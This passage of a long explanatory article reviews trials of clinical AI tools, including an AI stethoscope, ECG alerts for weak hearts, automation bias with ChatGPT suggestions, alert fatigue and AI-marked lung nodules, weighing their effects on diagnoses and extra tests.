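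| Risk of examined patients compared with the average | Their diagnoses without the device | Extra diagnoses with it | Rise in the practices' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 24 | 32 | 2% |
| 3 times as high | 73 | 97 | 7% |
| 5 times as high | 122 | 162 | 12% |

If the examined patients were at average risk, more than doubling their diagnoses would barely change the total, and the trial could easily have missed the difference. The second and third rows are harder to reconcile with the result, because the upper limit of the confidence interval is a 2% rise. Clinicians probably examined people at higher than average risk, so low use may not fully explain the result. However, the table somewhat exaggerates the expected rise, because a patient examined in the eleventh month had little time left to get a diagnosis.

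The trial also counted every type of heart failure as an outcome, which made any benefit from the device harder to show. The algorithm is designed to detect a low ejection fraction, but many people with heart failure have a normal one.

### Why the 2.3-fold figure is not the device's effect

A second analysis compared patients whom clinicians had examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients had 2.33 times as many diagnoses of heart failure (95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as many of atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as many of valve disease. The researchers presented this comparison at a conference in August 2025, and British news reports described the trial as a success. The published paper put the randomised comparison first.

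The trial randomised practices, but doctors still chose which patients to examine with the AI stethoscope. According to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, the researchers recommended the device only for patients with symptoms of heart problems. A doctor who followed that advice would use it on a patient with swollen ankles who gets breathless on the stairs. That patient is more likely than most to be diagnosed with heart failure soon, whichever stethoscope the doctor uses.

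The researchers tried to correct for this by matching each examined patient with a similar patient. But in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the matched patient needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, not a heart examination, so someone who had seen a doctor about a sore knee could qualify. Matching on age and medical history doesn't help much if the doctor used the stethoscope because of something the patient said at the consultation. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records, and the other half may have been different.

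In a comment on Lumley's post, Florian Klinglmueller adds that counting diagnoses does not show whether they are right. If a doctor rolled a die for each patient and diagnosed heart failure on every six, the number of diagnoses would rise sharply.

Hinze describes a smaller study that avoided the selection problem by examining all 357 participants with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one. Only 13 participants had heart sounds that indicate valve disease. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of them (92% sensitivity), and the ordinary one detected 6 (46%). The AI stethoscope also wrongly flagged 13% of the other participants, compared with 4% for the ordinary one. Trained study staff operated the AI device, so the study does not show what a busy doctor would achieve with it. Several of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer.

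False alarms were common in TRICORDER as well. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure were found not to have it after a blood test or heart scan. Testing about three patients for each one with heart failure may be acceptable if the first test is a cheap blood test, but the false alarms give doctors less reason to keep using a device that also takes extra time.

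### Why practices stopped using the stethoscope

Digital Health reported that by the end of the 12 months, 70% of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Pillay adds in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped completely and that five practices made 34% of all the recordings. The other 91 practices therefore averaged about 92 examinations each, or fewer than two a week.

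Clinicians said the device did not fit into their work. It was not connected to the health record, so they had to type in the results, and they sometimes struggled to get a clear signal. When asked what would most encourage them to use it, they ranked a connection to the record above payment.

Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, in which, he writes, alerts appeared automatically in the health record and uptake was nearly complete. But the Mayo researchers reported that the alerts came by email and that three-quarters of the clinicians were low adopters. The difference is that EAGLE's model ran automatically on every ECG, whereas in TRICORDER a clinician had to decide to use the device before there was any prediction. That probably helps to explain why EAGLE increased diagnoses despite its awkward emails. It also means that connecting the stethoscope to the record would remove only some of the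 work.

The trial's researchers conclude that the stethoscope performed well and that low use limited its impact. There is good evidence that low use limited its impact. The claim that it performed well rests mostly on the comparison of patients whom clinicians chose to examine with it, so it is still unclear whether the device would find more heart failure if doctors used it regularly.

### When clinicians trust a wrong answer

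Getting clinicians to use a tool more is desirable only if they can tell when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it in a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

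Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions.

Physicians who received the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three cases with errors, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points.

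Some of that gap may reflect a lack of help rather than automation bias. The trial compared good advice with bad advice, and a physician who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have done worse than one who received a correct suggestion. The trial had no group working without AI, which would have shown whether bad advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

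Clinicians can also trust AI too little. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 clinicians worked through cases with either GPT-4 or their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the clinicians who used their usual sources, so the clinicians with GPT-4 would have done better on these cases by trusting it more.

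### Correct advice that led to more tests

An experiment on sore throats found signs of both problems in the same clinicians. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) showed 121 American clinicians written cases with photographs of the patient's throat. The clinicians said whether each patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection, and whether they would recommend home care, prescribe antibiotics or send the patient for a test.

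For the first four cases, the clinicians saw the Centor score, a standard estimate based on age and signs such as fever and swollen glands. For the next four, they saw a positive or negative answer that they believed came from an AI model. The researchers had written these answers themselves, and all were correct. They randomly assigned each clinician to see the answers with one of three kinds of supporting information.

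| What clinicians saw | Strep cases they identified | Patients without strep whom they sent for a test | Trust rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 30% | 4.95 |
| AI answer with accuracy figures | 62% | 45% | 4.65 |
| AI answer with a chart of features such as redness and pus | 60% | 51% | 4.62 |
| AI answer with similar photographs | 62% | 40% | 4.82 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but they said they trusted it less and wanted more tests to confirm its answers. Among 100 patients without strep, the accuracy figures would lead to 15 extra tests and the feature chart to 21. The smaller rise with similar photographs could be due to chance. Each extra test would mean a trip to a clinic for someone who had chosen a remote appointment, probably to avoid that trip.

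The experiment doesn't establish that the wrong kind of explanation causes unnecessary testing, because the differences in testing between the three AI versions were not statistically significant. The comparison with the Centor score is also hard to interpret, because the score always came first and was shown with different patients. The score also gave a probability of strep, which was only 11% to 17% even for patients who had it. Clinicians would understandably call a case negative at that probability, which may be why they identified so few strep cases.

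Gomez and colleagues suggest that clinicians wanted more tests because the AI was unfamiliar, whereas medical organisations have long endorsed the Centor score. If so, the extra testing might fade as clinicians get used to the tool. It might also be worth keeping for a while, since the tests were unnecessary only because the AI was always right. With a real model, some of them would catch mistakes.

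Better advice does not necessarily lead to fewer tests or referrals in other settings either. Ba Srada and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI in remote consultations, including this one, and none showed fewer unnecessary referrals.

### Interruptions, reminders and alert fatigue

Hospitals can interrupt clinicians or remind them repeatedly to get more of a response, but both may make clinicians pay less attention to the next alert. Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' response when they see too many alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. One is overload, when clinicians have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, when they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. The hourly decline in the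 emergency department looks like overload, while the decline over four weeks could be desensitisation or the novelty wearing off.

Most of the evidence comes from older, rule-based drug warnings. Across health systems, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two American medical centres where clinicians overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

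Many alerts may deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden about 44 of the 48, but a doctor who has dismissed dozens of useless alerts may also dismiss the four or so that matter. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version better.

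Adding alerts can reduce the number that clinicians act on. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. Suppose a doctor accepts half of alerts that appear alone, and each extra alert lowers the acceptance rate for all of them by 30%. The doctor would then accept about 74 alerts over 100 visits with three alerts each, but only about 69 over 100 visits with four.

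| Alerts in one visit | Share accepted | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.60 |

In this example, the fourth alert does more harm than good unless it is more important than the others. The true pattern may be less severe, because patients who set off many alerts tend to be sicker, and their doctors may have better reasons to decline the alerts.

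The suicide-risk trial in Tennessee is the best evidence here in favour of interrupting clinicians. Its pop-up greatly increased the number of clinicians who said they would assess the patient, but only 63 of the 121 visits at which they said so had an assessment in the notes. At the other visits, the clinician may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, or may have clicked just to close the window. Even so, documented assessments followed 22% of the pop-ups and 4% of the passive notices, which is about one extra assessment for every five or six interruptions.

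The trial was too small to show whether the assessments achieve enough to make that worthwhile. Researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days. The trial also lasted only six months and involved only 8% of the clinics' visits, so clinicians had little chance to tire of the pop-up. Some hospitals go further and use a hard stop, which blocks any other work until the clinician responds. A clinician in a hurry can still choose whichever answer closes the window fastest.

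Reminders have a similar weakness. In EAGLE, clinicians kept receiving emails until they ordered an echocardiogram or gave a reason for declining. Barry and colleagues interviewed some of these clinicians, who found the repeated emails irritating and lost track of which alerts they had already dealt with.

Interrupting doctors makes most sense when a delay is dangerous and false alarms are rare. A possible weak heart can usually wait until the patient's next visit, when the doctor can discuss the scan and order it in a minute. For alerts like Anna's, a hospital might do better to show the result at that visit and send a single reminder if no one acts on it.

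Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work depends on the threshold, how repeat alerts are handled and how often the model flags risks that clinicians already know about. Raising the threshold means missing more patients. Suppressing repeat alerts and alerts about known disease misses far fewer, provided the health record accurately shows which patients already have a diagnosis.

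## Electrocardiogram alerts and the use of heart ultrasound

Two large randomised trials, one in American primary care and one in a Taiwanese hospital, tested ECG alerts for weak hearts. In both trials, echocardiograms revealed more weak hearts while the total number of scans hardly changed, though for different reasons.

### How a model finds signs of a weak heart in an ECG

An ECG does not show the heart's pumping directly, so a model has to be trained on ECGs paired with echocardiograms to learn which electrical patterns tend to go with a weak heart. For the model sold by Anumana, an American company, the paired tests were no more than two weeks apart, according to a copy of the FDA clearance hosted by Innolitics. The training program compares the model's score for each ECG with the ejection fraction from the echocardiogram, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, without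 anyone specifying the patterns in advance.

Researchers have since tried to work out what such models use. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that highlight the parts of a tracing that most influence the score. These are mainly the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears as the main chambers activate, and the T wave, the slower bump as they recover. One analysis extracted six signs that cardiologists would recognise, including slow activation, low voltage and abnormal Q waves, which often mark an old heart attack. After cardiologists studied these signs, their accuracy at identifying a weak heart from ECGs rose from 62.9% to 73.9%. The highlighting methods deserve some caution, though, because they can produce equally plausible pictures from an untrained model.

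Any of these signs can appear in a heart that pumps normally, and a weak heart may show none of them. Bollmann and colleagues describe a test of Anumana's model on 13,960 patients at four American health systems. For an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the model had a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 83.6% and a positive predictive value of 30.5%. More than two-thirds of the flagged patients therefore did not have the condition, and only a test that shows the heart contracting, such as an echocardiogram, can identify those who did. A negative result does not rule out a weak heart. The software could not use 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs that the hospitals supplied, and the sensitivity was 76.5% in an analysis that accounted for them.

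Some false alarms may be early warnings, because patients with a positive ECG result and a normal echocardiogram are more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. Nobody has yet established whether doctors should scan these patients again, or when.

### EAGLE: more scans for flagged patients

EAGLE was the first large trial of such a model in routine care. Its main paper, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), covers 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics or hospitals. The 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and had an ECG as part of ordinary care. The model analyzed every ECG, but only clinicians in the intervention teams saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose clinicians were alerted with similar patients whose clinicians were not.

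The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days, a looser definition of a weak heart than the 40% cutoff in Anumana's test. Clinicians made this diagnosis in 2.1% of patients in the intervention group and 1.6% in the comparison group (P = 0.007). Among flagged patients, they made it in 19.5% and 14.5%, respectively. The alerts increased diagnoses even though many clinicians seldom acted on them.

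With the alerts, 19.2% of patients had an echocardiogram, compared with 18.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.17). Among flagged patients, the rates were 49.6% with the alerts and 38.1% without, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the total hardly moved

The tool does not appear to have moved scans from low-risk patients to high-risk ones in EAGLE, though the figures above could suggest that it did. Such a shift would have left unflagged patients with fewer scans in the intervention group than in the control group, and the counts that Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* show no sign of this. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a similar effect in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening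 for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, writing that AI alerts could reduce the number of scans doctors order on intuition or for vague symptoms.

| Patients who had an echocardiogram | With alerts | Without alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 343 of 692 (49.6%) | 253 of 664 (38.1%) | +11.5 points |
| Not flagged | 1,879 of 10,881 (17.3%) | 1,764 of 10,404 (17.0%) | +0.3 points |
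| All | 2,222 of 11,573 (19.2%) | 2,017 of 11,068 (18.2%) | +1.0 point |

The total hardly moved because the model flagged only 6% of patients. A large rise in a small group adds little to the overall rate:

0.06 × 11.5 ≈ 0.7 extra scans per 100 patients

The other 0.3 came from unflagged patients and could easily be due to chance. The scan rate among unflagged patients would have had to fall from 17.0% to about 16.2% to cancel out the extra scans in flagged patients, but it rose slightly.

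EAGLE was also too small to detect a change of this size reliably. Even ignoring the extra uncertainty from randomising whole teams, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rise was at least 1.5 scans per 100 patients. Hospitals should therefore not assume that the alerts will add no scans. At EAGLE's rate, a hospital that performs ECGs on 50,000 such patients a year would need about 340 more scans for flagged patients alone.

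### How many extra scans each diagnosis took

For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses:

11.5 ÷ 5.0 = 2.3 extra scans per extra diagnosis

Without the alerts, about 38% of the scans in flagged patients found a weak heart (14.5 ÷ 38.1), compared with about 43% of the extra scans (5.0 ÷ 11.5). Both yields are high, so doctors were not using scans on patients with little chance of disease. Some of the 349 flagged patients who had no scan probably had weak hearts too, though nobody knows how many.

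The ratio of 2.3 is imprecise. A simple calculation that ignores clustering gives a plausible range of about 1 to 9 extra diagnoses per 100 flagged patients. If the number of extra scans stayed at 11.5, that would mean about 1.3 to 11 extra scans per extra diagnosis.

The number of extra scans per extra diagnosis also depends on which diagnoses count. Heart failure guidelines define a reduced ejection fraction as 40% or less. Thao and colleagues' percentages imply that doctors found one this low in 78 of the 692 flagged patients with alerts and 56 of the 664 without. Each extra such diagnosis took about four extra scans, although the difference in diagnoses among flagged patients could be due to chance.

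Neither ratio includes later tests. A patient newly found to have a weak heart may need another scan to look for the cause, and a patient without one may have an incidental finding that leads to more tests, as when Anna Berg's neighbour had a CT scan because of a wide aorta.

### The Taiwan trial: more diagnoses from fewer scans

Doctors already watch hospital inpatients closely and can scan them quickly, unlike the mostly primary care patients in EAGLE. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model on 13,631 inpatients at a teaching hospital in Taipei, all cared for by non-cardiologists. If the model rated a patient in the intervention group as high risk, the doctor saw an on-screen warning in real time.

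The researchers randomised patients by medical record number, so the same doctor could treat patients from both groups, and contamination between the groups may have hidden part of the tool's effect.

Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 1.5% of patients with the alerts and 1.1% without (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). Total echocardiogram use was 17.1% with the alerts and 17.3% without. These overall results look much like EAGLE's, but the pattern among flagged patients was almost the reverse.

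| Among flagged patients | EAGLE, without → with alerts | Taiwan, without → with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 38.1% → 49.6% | 42.5% → 36.7% |
| Scans that found a weak heart | about 38% → 39% | 20.2% → 34.2% |
| New diagnosis | 14.5% → 19.5% | 8.9% → 13.0% |

In EAGLE, clinicians found more weak hearts because they ordered more scans, and the share of scans that found one stayed the same. In Taiwan, clinicians scanned a smaller share of flagged patients with the alerts than without them (231 of 629 versus 248 of 583) but found more weak hearts (79 versus 50). Tsai and colleagues' main analysis found no significant difference in scan rates among flagged patients, although a simple comparison of the two rates gives a P value of about 0.04.

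Ahmed and colleagues compare the trials differently, giving a positive predictive value of 34.2% for the Taiwanese tool and about 19.5% for the one in EAGLE. But the 19.5% is the share of all flagged patients who got a diagnosis, including the half who never had a scan. Among only those who were scanned, the basis used for the Taiwanese tool, the EAGLE figure is about 39%.

The alerts in Taiwan did not help doctors find more patients with the weakest hearts, those with an ejection fraction of 30% or less. Doctors found 18 such patients in each group, probably because they notice most of them without an alert. The clearest increase in detection was among patients with an ejection fraction between 31% and 40%.

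That matters because the researchers changed the main outcome. They had registered a multicentre trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. The trial they ran was at one hospital and used a 50% threshold over 30 days. They updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients entered the trial. They disclose the changes and argue that the 50% threshold is more relevant to inpatients, but success on the original outcome would have depended almost entirely on patients between 31% and 35%, whom the paper does not count separately.

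### Did cardiologists choose better patients to scan?

Tsai and colleagues think the yield rose because the alerts led doctors to consult cardiologists, who then helped choose which patients to scan. Consultations among flagged patients rose from 23.5% to 29.3% (P = 0.027). But the researchers chose to analyse consultations only after seeing the scan results, and they call this explanation a hypothesis for later trials to test.

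Their own figures allow a partial test of whether consultation was the main reason for the higher yield. If it were, the yield should have changed little among patients who had no consultation.

| Flagged patients | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation: had a scan | 68 of 137 (50%) | 96 of 184 (52%) |
| Consultation: scans that found a weak heart | 17 of 68 (25%) | 36 of 96 (38%) |
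| No consultation: had a scan | 180 of 446 (40%) | 135 of 445 (30%) |
| No consultation: scans that found a weak heart | 33 of 180 (18%) | 43 of 135 (32%) |

The yield rose by about the same amount whether or not a cardiologist was involved. Suppose the alerts had only moved patients towards consultation, leaving the yield on each route as it was without alerts. The overall yield would then have been:

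(96 × 25.0% + 135 × 18.3%) ÷ 231 ≈ 21%

The shift towards consultation therefore accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 14-point rise in yield. This calculation is not conclusive, because doctors chose whom to refer and the patients on each route may have differed between the groups. Some consultations may also have followed an abnormal scan instead of leading to it, so the extra diagnoses may have caused some of the extra consultations.

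Tsai and colleagues also suggest that the warnings made doctors more confident and so more selective, while doctors without them ordered scans as a precaution. This fits the fall in scans among patients without a consultation, but it is odd that a warning of a possible weak heart would lead a doctor to order fewer heart scans. Doctors received the warning for every flagged patient, so by itself it could not show which of those patients most needed a scan. They would have had to judge that another way, perhaps by examining them more carefully.

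The flagged patients in the intervention group may also, by chance, have included more people with weak hearts, which would have raised the yield on both routes. About 60% of flagged patients had no scan, so nobody can check this. The increase in diagnoses is reasonably well supported, but its cause is unclear.

### Ordering the scan or asking a specialist

Consultation is a real alternative to ordering a scan directly, even if it explains little of the Taiwanese result. Which is better probably depends on where the patient is.

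If Anna Berg's family doctor referred her to a cardiologist, she would face another wait and another appointment, and the cardiologist would probably order an echocardiogram anyway. Her family doctor can avoid that step by ordering the echocardiogram directly. EAGLE's results fit this reasoning. Thao and colleagues report that the alerts raised echocardiogram use among flagged outpatients from 30.5% to 49.2%, a rise of almost 19 percentage points, compared with 11.5 points among all flagged patients, including inpatients. The alerts seem to have made the most difference where fewer patients would have had a scan without them.

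In a hospital, a cardiologist can often see the patient the same day. The cardiologist may know of a recent heart ultrasound done elsewhere, or decide that a patient dying of another illness would gain nothing from one. Many inpatients already get this scan for other reasons, so there is less to gain from a general push for more scans.

The two trials do not prove that the setting was responsible, because the alerts also differed. EAGLE's emails suggested an echocardiogram, while doctors in the Taiwanese trial received a warning that the patient was at high risk and decided the next step themselves. A hospital may therefore be able to influence which route doctors take by changing the wording. Testing this would require a trial that randomises the wording within one setting.

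Across the whole trial, 498 of 6,840 patients with the alerts had a cardiology consultation (7.3%), compared with 424 of 6,791 without (6.2%). That is about one more consultation per 100 patients, or roughly two for each extra diagnosis. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the tool improved diagnosis without increasing overall use of healthcare, but use stayed level only for scans. A hospital with spare scanning capacity and overworked cardiologists might prefer EAGLE's approach.

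Combining the trials does not settle whether alerts increase workload. Ahmed and colleagues pooled EAGLE, the Taiwan trial and a Nigerian trial in pregnant and recently pregnant women, and found a 36% increase in new diagnoses (95% confidence interval, 12% to 64%). The Nigerian trial adds little evidence about alerts in ordinary care, because its protocol gave everyone in the intervention group an echocardiogram. For echocardiogram use, the researchers pooled only the other two trials and found a 2% increase (confidence interval, 4% fall to 9% rise). If 18% of patients normally have a scan, a 9% rise would mean 1.6 more scans per 100 patients, which is more than EAGLE found. The researchers formally rated the certainty of both results as low, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the evidence on diagnoses as high-certainty.

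### The multicentre trial that stopped early

A larger trial, AIM ECG-AI, was meant to test whether EAGLE's result holds outside Mayo Clinic. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports that Mayo licensed the EAGLE algorithm to Anumana, which later sponsored the new trial. *A multicenter pragmatic implementation study of AI-ECG-based clinical decision support software*, by Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues, described the plan in 2025. The trial would include about 790 clinicians in primary care and cardiology and more than 32,000 patient visits. The alert would appear when a clinician opened the patient's record, which might avoid some of the trouble with EAGLE's emails. The main outcome was an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and the researchers also planned to explore hospital admissions and deaths. They expected the main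 results in early 2026.

The trial stopped early with 11,610 patients, about a third of the planned number of visits, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, a copy of the registry record. Another copy, on the website Syfrah (2023), dates the trial from June 2024 to May 2025 and lists only the published plan under related publications. Neither copy gives a reason for stopping. Ahmed and colleagues updated their search on 20 September 2026, almost 16 months after the trial ended, and found no results from it.

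The trial may have been terminated for reasons other than the tool failing, such as lack of money, slow recruitment or a change in the sponsor's plans. But a trial of 11,610 patients would probably have been too small for its main outcome. In EAGLE, 0.9% of patients with the alerts and 0.6% without had a new diagnosis at the 40% threshold. If the true difference were the same, the trial would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting it. The results would still be useful, because they would show how clinicians at other health systems responded and could be pooled with EAGLE's. Until they appear, the randomised evidence for EAGLE's approach in general primary care comes from a single health system that owns a stake in the technology.

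### Hospital admissions and survival

Neither completed trial shows that the alerts reduce hospital admissions or deaths. EAGLE did not include either as an endpoint. The Taiwan trial did not measure later admissions, and 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alerts, compared with 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17).

The mortality result is weak evidence about the value of early diagnosis. Doctors with the alerts made only 33 more diagnoses than those without, while about 300 patients died in each group. Even if treatment had saved one in five of those 33 patients within a month, it would have prevented only about seven deaths, far too few for the trial to detect.

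There are good reasons to expect some benefit, because drug trials have found that treating a weak heart early delays heart failure. For their cost-effectiveness model, Thao and colleagues assumed that 9.8% of untreated patients develop heart failure each year, compared with 6.5% of treated ones. In EAGLE, clinicians with the alerts found about 29 more patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less than the comparison group's rate would predict. If all 29 started treatment and would otherwise have gone without it, the expected benefit in the first year would be:

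29 × (0.098 − 0.065) ≈ 1 fewer case of heart failure

That is one case among the 11,573 patients in the intervention group. The benefit could grow over several years, but only for patients whose weak hearts would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. If most of the patients found through the alerts would have been diagnosed within a few months anyway, the alerts would have given them only those extra months of treatment.

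Treatment did usually follow diagnosis. Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients in the earlier trial received at least one prescription, most often a beta-blocker. They do not say how many of these prescriptions were new, and some patients may already have been taking a beta-blocker for high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

Following only diagnosed patients would be misleading. Earlier detection makes survival after diagnosis look longer even if patients die no later than they otherwise would have, and including patients whose mild disease would never have troubled them makes the average outcome look better. A fair test has to count admissions and deaths among all randomised patients, starting from the date of the ECG. The ELEGANT trial, in Asian patients, plans to count hospital admissions and emergency visits for heart failure as well as diagnoses, according to Tundra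 Space's *ECG Low Ejection Fraction Detection and Guiding in AI Navigated Treatment Era*. It had not reported results by September 2026.

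## Image-reading tools and follow-up scans

An ECG alert usually leads to one echocardiogram, which shows whether the heart is weak, but a mark on a chest scan can lead to a series of further scans, because a radiologist often can't tell from one image whether a small spot in the lung is harmless. In one randomised trial, software that marks such spots doubled the share of people whom radiologists advised to have another scan. In breast screening, a tool that marks suspicious spots barely increased the number of women called back.

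### How a mark leads to another scan

Anna Berg's neighbour, whose heart ultrasound led to a CT scan of his aorta, could enter such a series by accident, because the CT also shows his lungs. The hospital's software might draw a box around a 6-millimetre nodule, a small round spot. The radiologist can dismiss the mark if, for instance, the spot is really a blood vessel seen end-on. If she accepts it, she measures the nodule and describes it in her report.

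The radiologist then follows a guideline that bases the next step mainly on the nodule's size. For a solid nodule of 6 to 8 millimetres found by chance, the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, generally advises another CT in 6 to 12 months. For screening scans, many radiologists use the American College of Radiology's Lung-RADS categories. Category 3 normally means another scan in six months, and category 4 means one in three months or an earlier test such as a biopsy. The software only marks the spot, and if the radiologist accepts the mark, the guideline usually determines the follow-up.

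Someone still has to book the scan, and the patient has to attend. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes PINPOINT, a pilot at six European hospitals that combined nodule-marking software with an online system in which a staff member tracked every referral and follow-up. Such a system should prevent dangerous nodules from being forgotten, but it also leads to more scans of harmless ones.

Follow-up tests after an AI-assisted reading can save a life. *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows images from a person who had a chest X-ray at a routine health check. The software gave a faint spot an 81.1% probability of being abnormal, and the radiologist reported the X-ray as positive. A CT scan showed a nodule 1.1 centimetres across, and a needle biopsy confirmed lung cancer. Most nodules are not cancer, though, and Applied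 Radiology's *AI Deep Learning Model Boosts Accuracy in Lung Nodule Risk Assessment* lists extra scans, invasive procedures and anxiety among the harms of false positives in lung screening.

Each new scan can also reveal something else. If a fixed share r of scans leads to one more scan, whether for the same nodule or a new finding, the total is:

Total scans = first follow-up scans ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 15%, 100 follow-up scans become about 118. With r at 40%, they become about 167.

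### The low-dose CT trial

In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested a commercial AI tool that detected, classified and measured lung nodules. They studied 911 people without symptoms who had chosen to have a health check at Seoul National University Hospital between May and September 2025. The check included a low-dose chest CT, which uses less radiation than a usual chest CT. The researchers randomly assigned 447 people to have their scans read with the tool, and radiologists read the other 464 scans without it. Ten chest radiologists took part and reported only nodules of at least 4 millimetres.

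| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any nodule reported | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Nodule in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Follow-up CT recommended | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| Reading time per scan | 187 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Lung cancer diagnosed during follow-up | 0 | 0 |

The tool led radiologists to recommend about eight more follow-up scans per 100 people scanned. The trial counted recommendations, so the number of follow-up scans people actually had could be lower. The difference in reading time could be due to chance.

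The evidence that follow-up advice increased is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The published P value is 0.04, while a simple comparison of 15.3% with 7.4% would give about 0.0002. The published analysis presumably allowed for differences among the ten radiologists, in which case the effect may have depended a good deal on who read the scan.

The absence of cancer is not good evidence that the extra nodules were harmless. The median follow-up was about 215 days, or seven months, so a scan recommended for six months' time would barely have taken place. The trial was also small, and about 30 more people had a category 3 or 4 nodule reported than would have without the tool. If 2% of those nodules were cancer, the expected number of extra cancers would be 0.6, so finding none would be unsurprising. The same calculation suggests that any benefit in such a low-risk group would require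 a lot of scanning. Yee reports in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* that the researchers were also concerned about this.

Tests on stored scans can produce more favourable results. Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes one in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity by 24.3% "without meaningfully raising false positives". The results don't necessarily conflict, because a harmless 7-millimetre nodule is a false positive in a count of cancers but a correct detection in a count of nodules. Radiologists may also behave differently when their report affects a real patient, because they may have to explain why they ignored a mark on a spot that turned out to be cancer.

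A longer randomised trial, listed in the registry copy on Syfrah, is comparing low-dose CT read with and without AI. It will count lung cancers and deaths and has almost six years to run. With a target of 1,120 participants, it is probably too small to show an effect on deaths.

### An earlier trial with chest X-rays

Researchers at the same hospital had already tested a different tool on chest X-rays, which show far fewer small nodules than CT. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* (2022) describes this trial, in which 10,476 adults had a chest X-ray at a health check. One of three experienced radiologists read each X-ray, with the software's results available for only half of the participants. The main outcome was whether the radiologists detected serious nodules that a CT scan confirmed within three months. A solid nodule had to be larger than 8 millimetres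 to count.

| | With AI (5,238 people) | Without AI (5,238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray reports | 122 (2.3%) | 100 (1.9%) |
| Serious nodules detected | 31 (0.59%) | 13 (0.25%) |
| False referrals | 56 (45.9% of positive reports) | 56 (56.0% of positive reports) |
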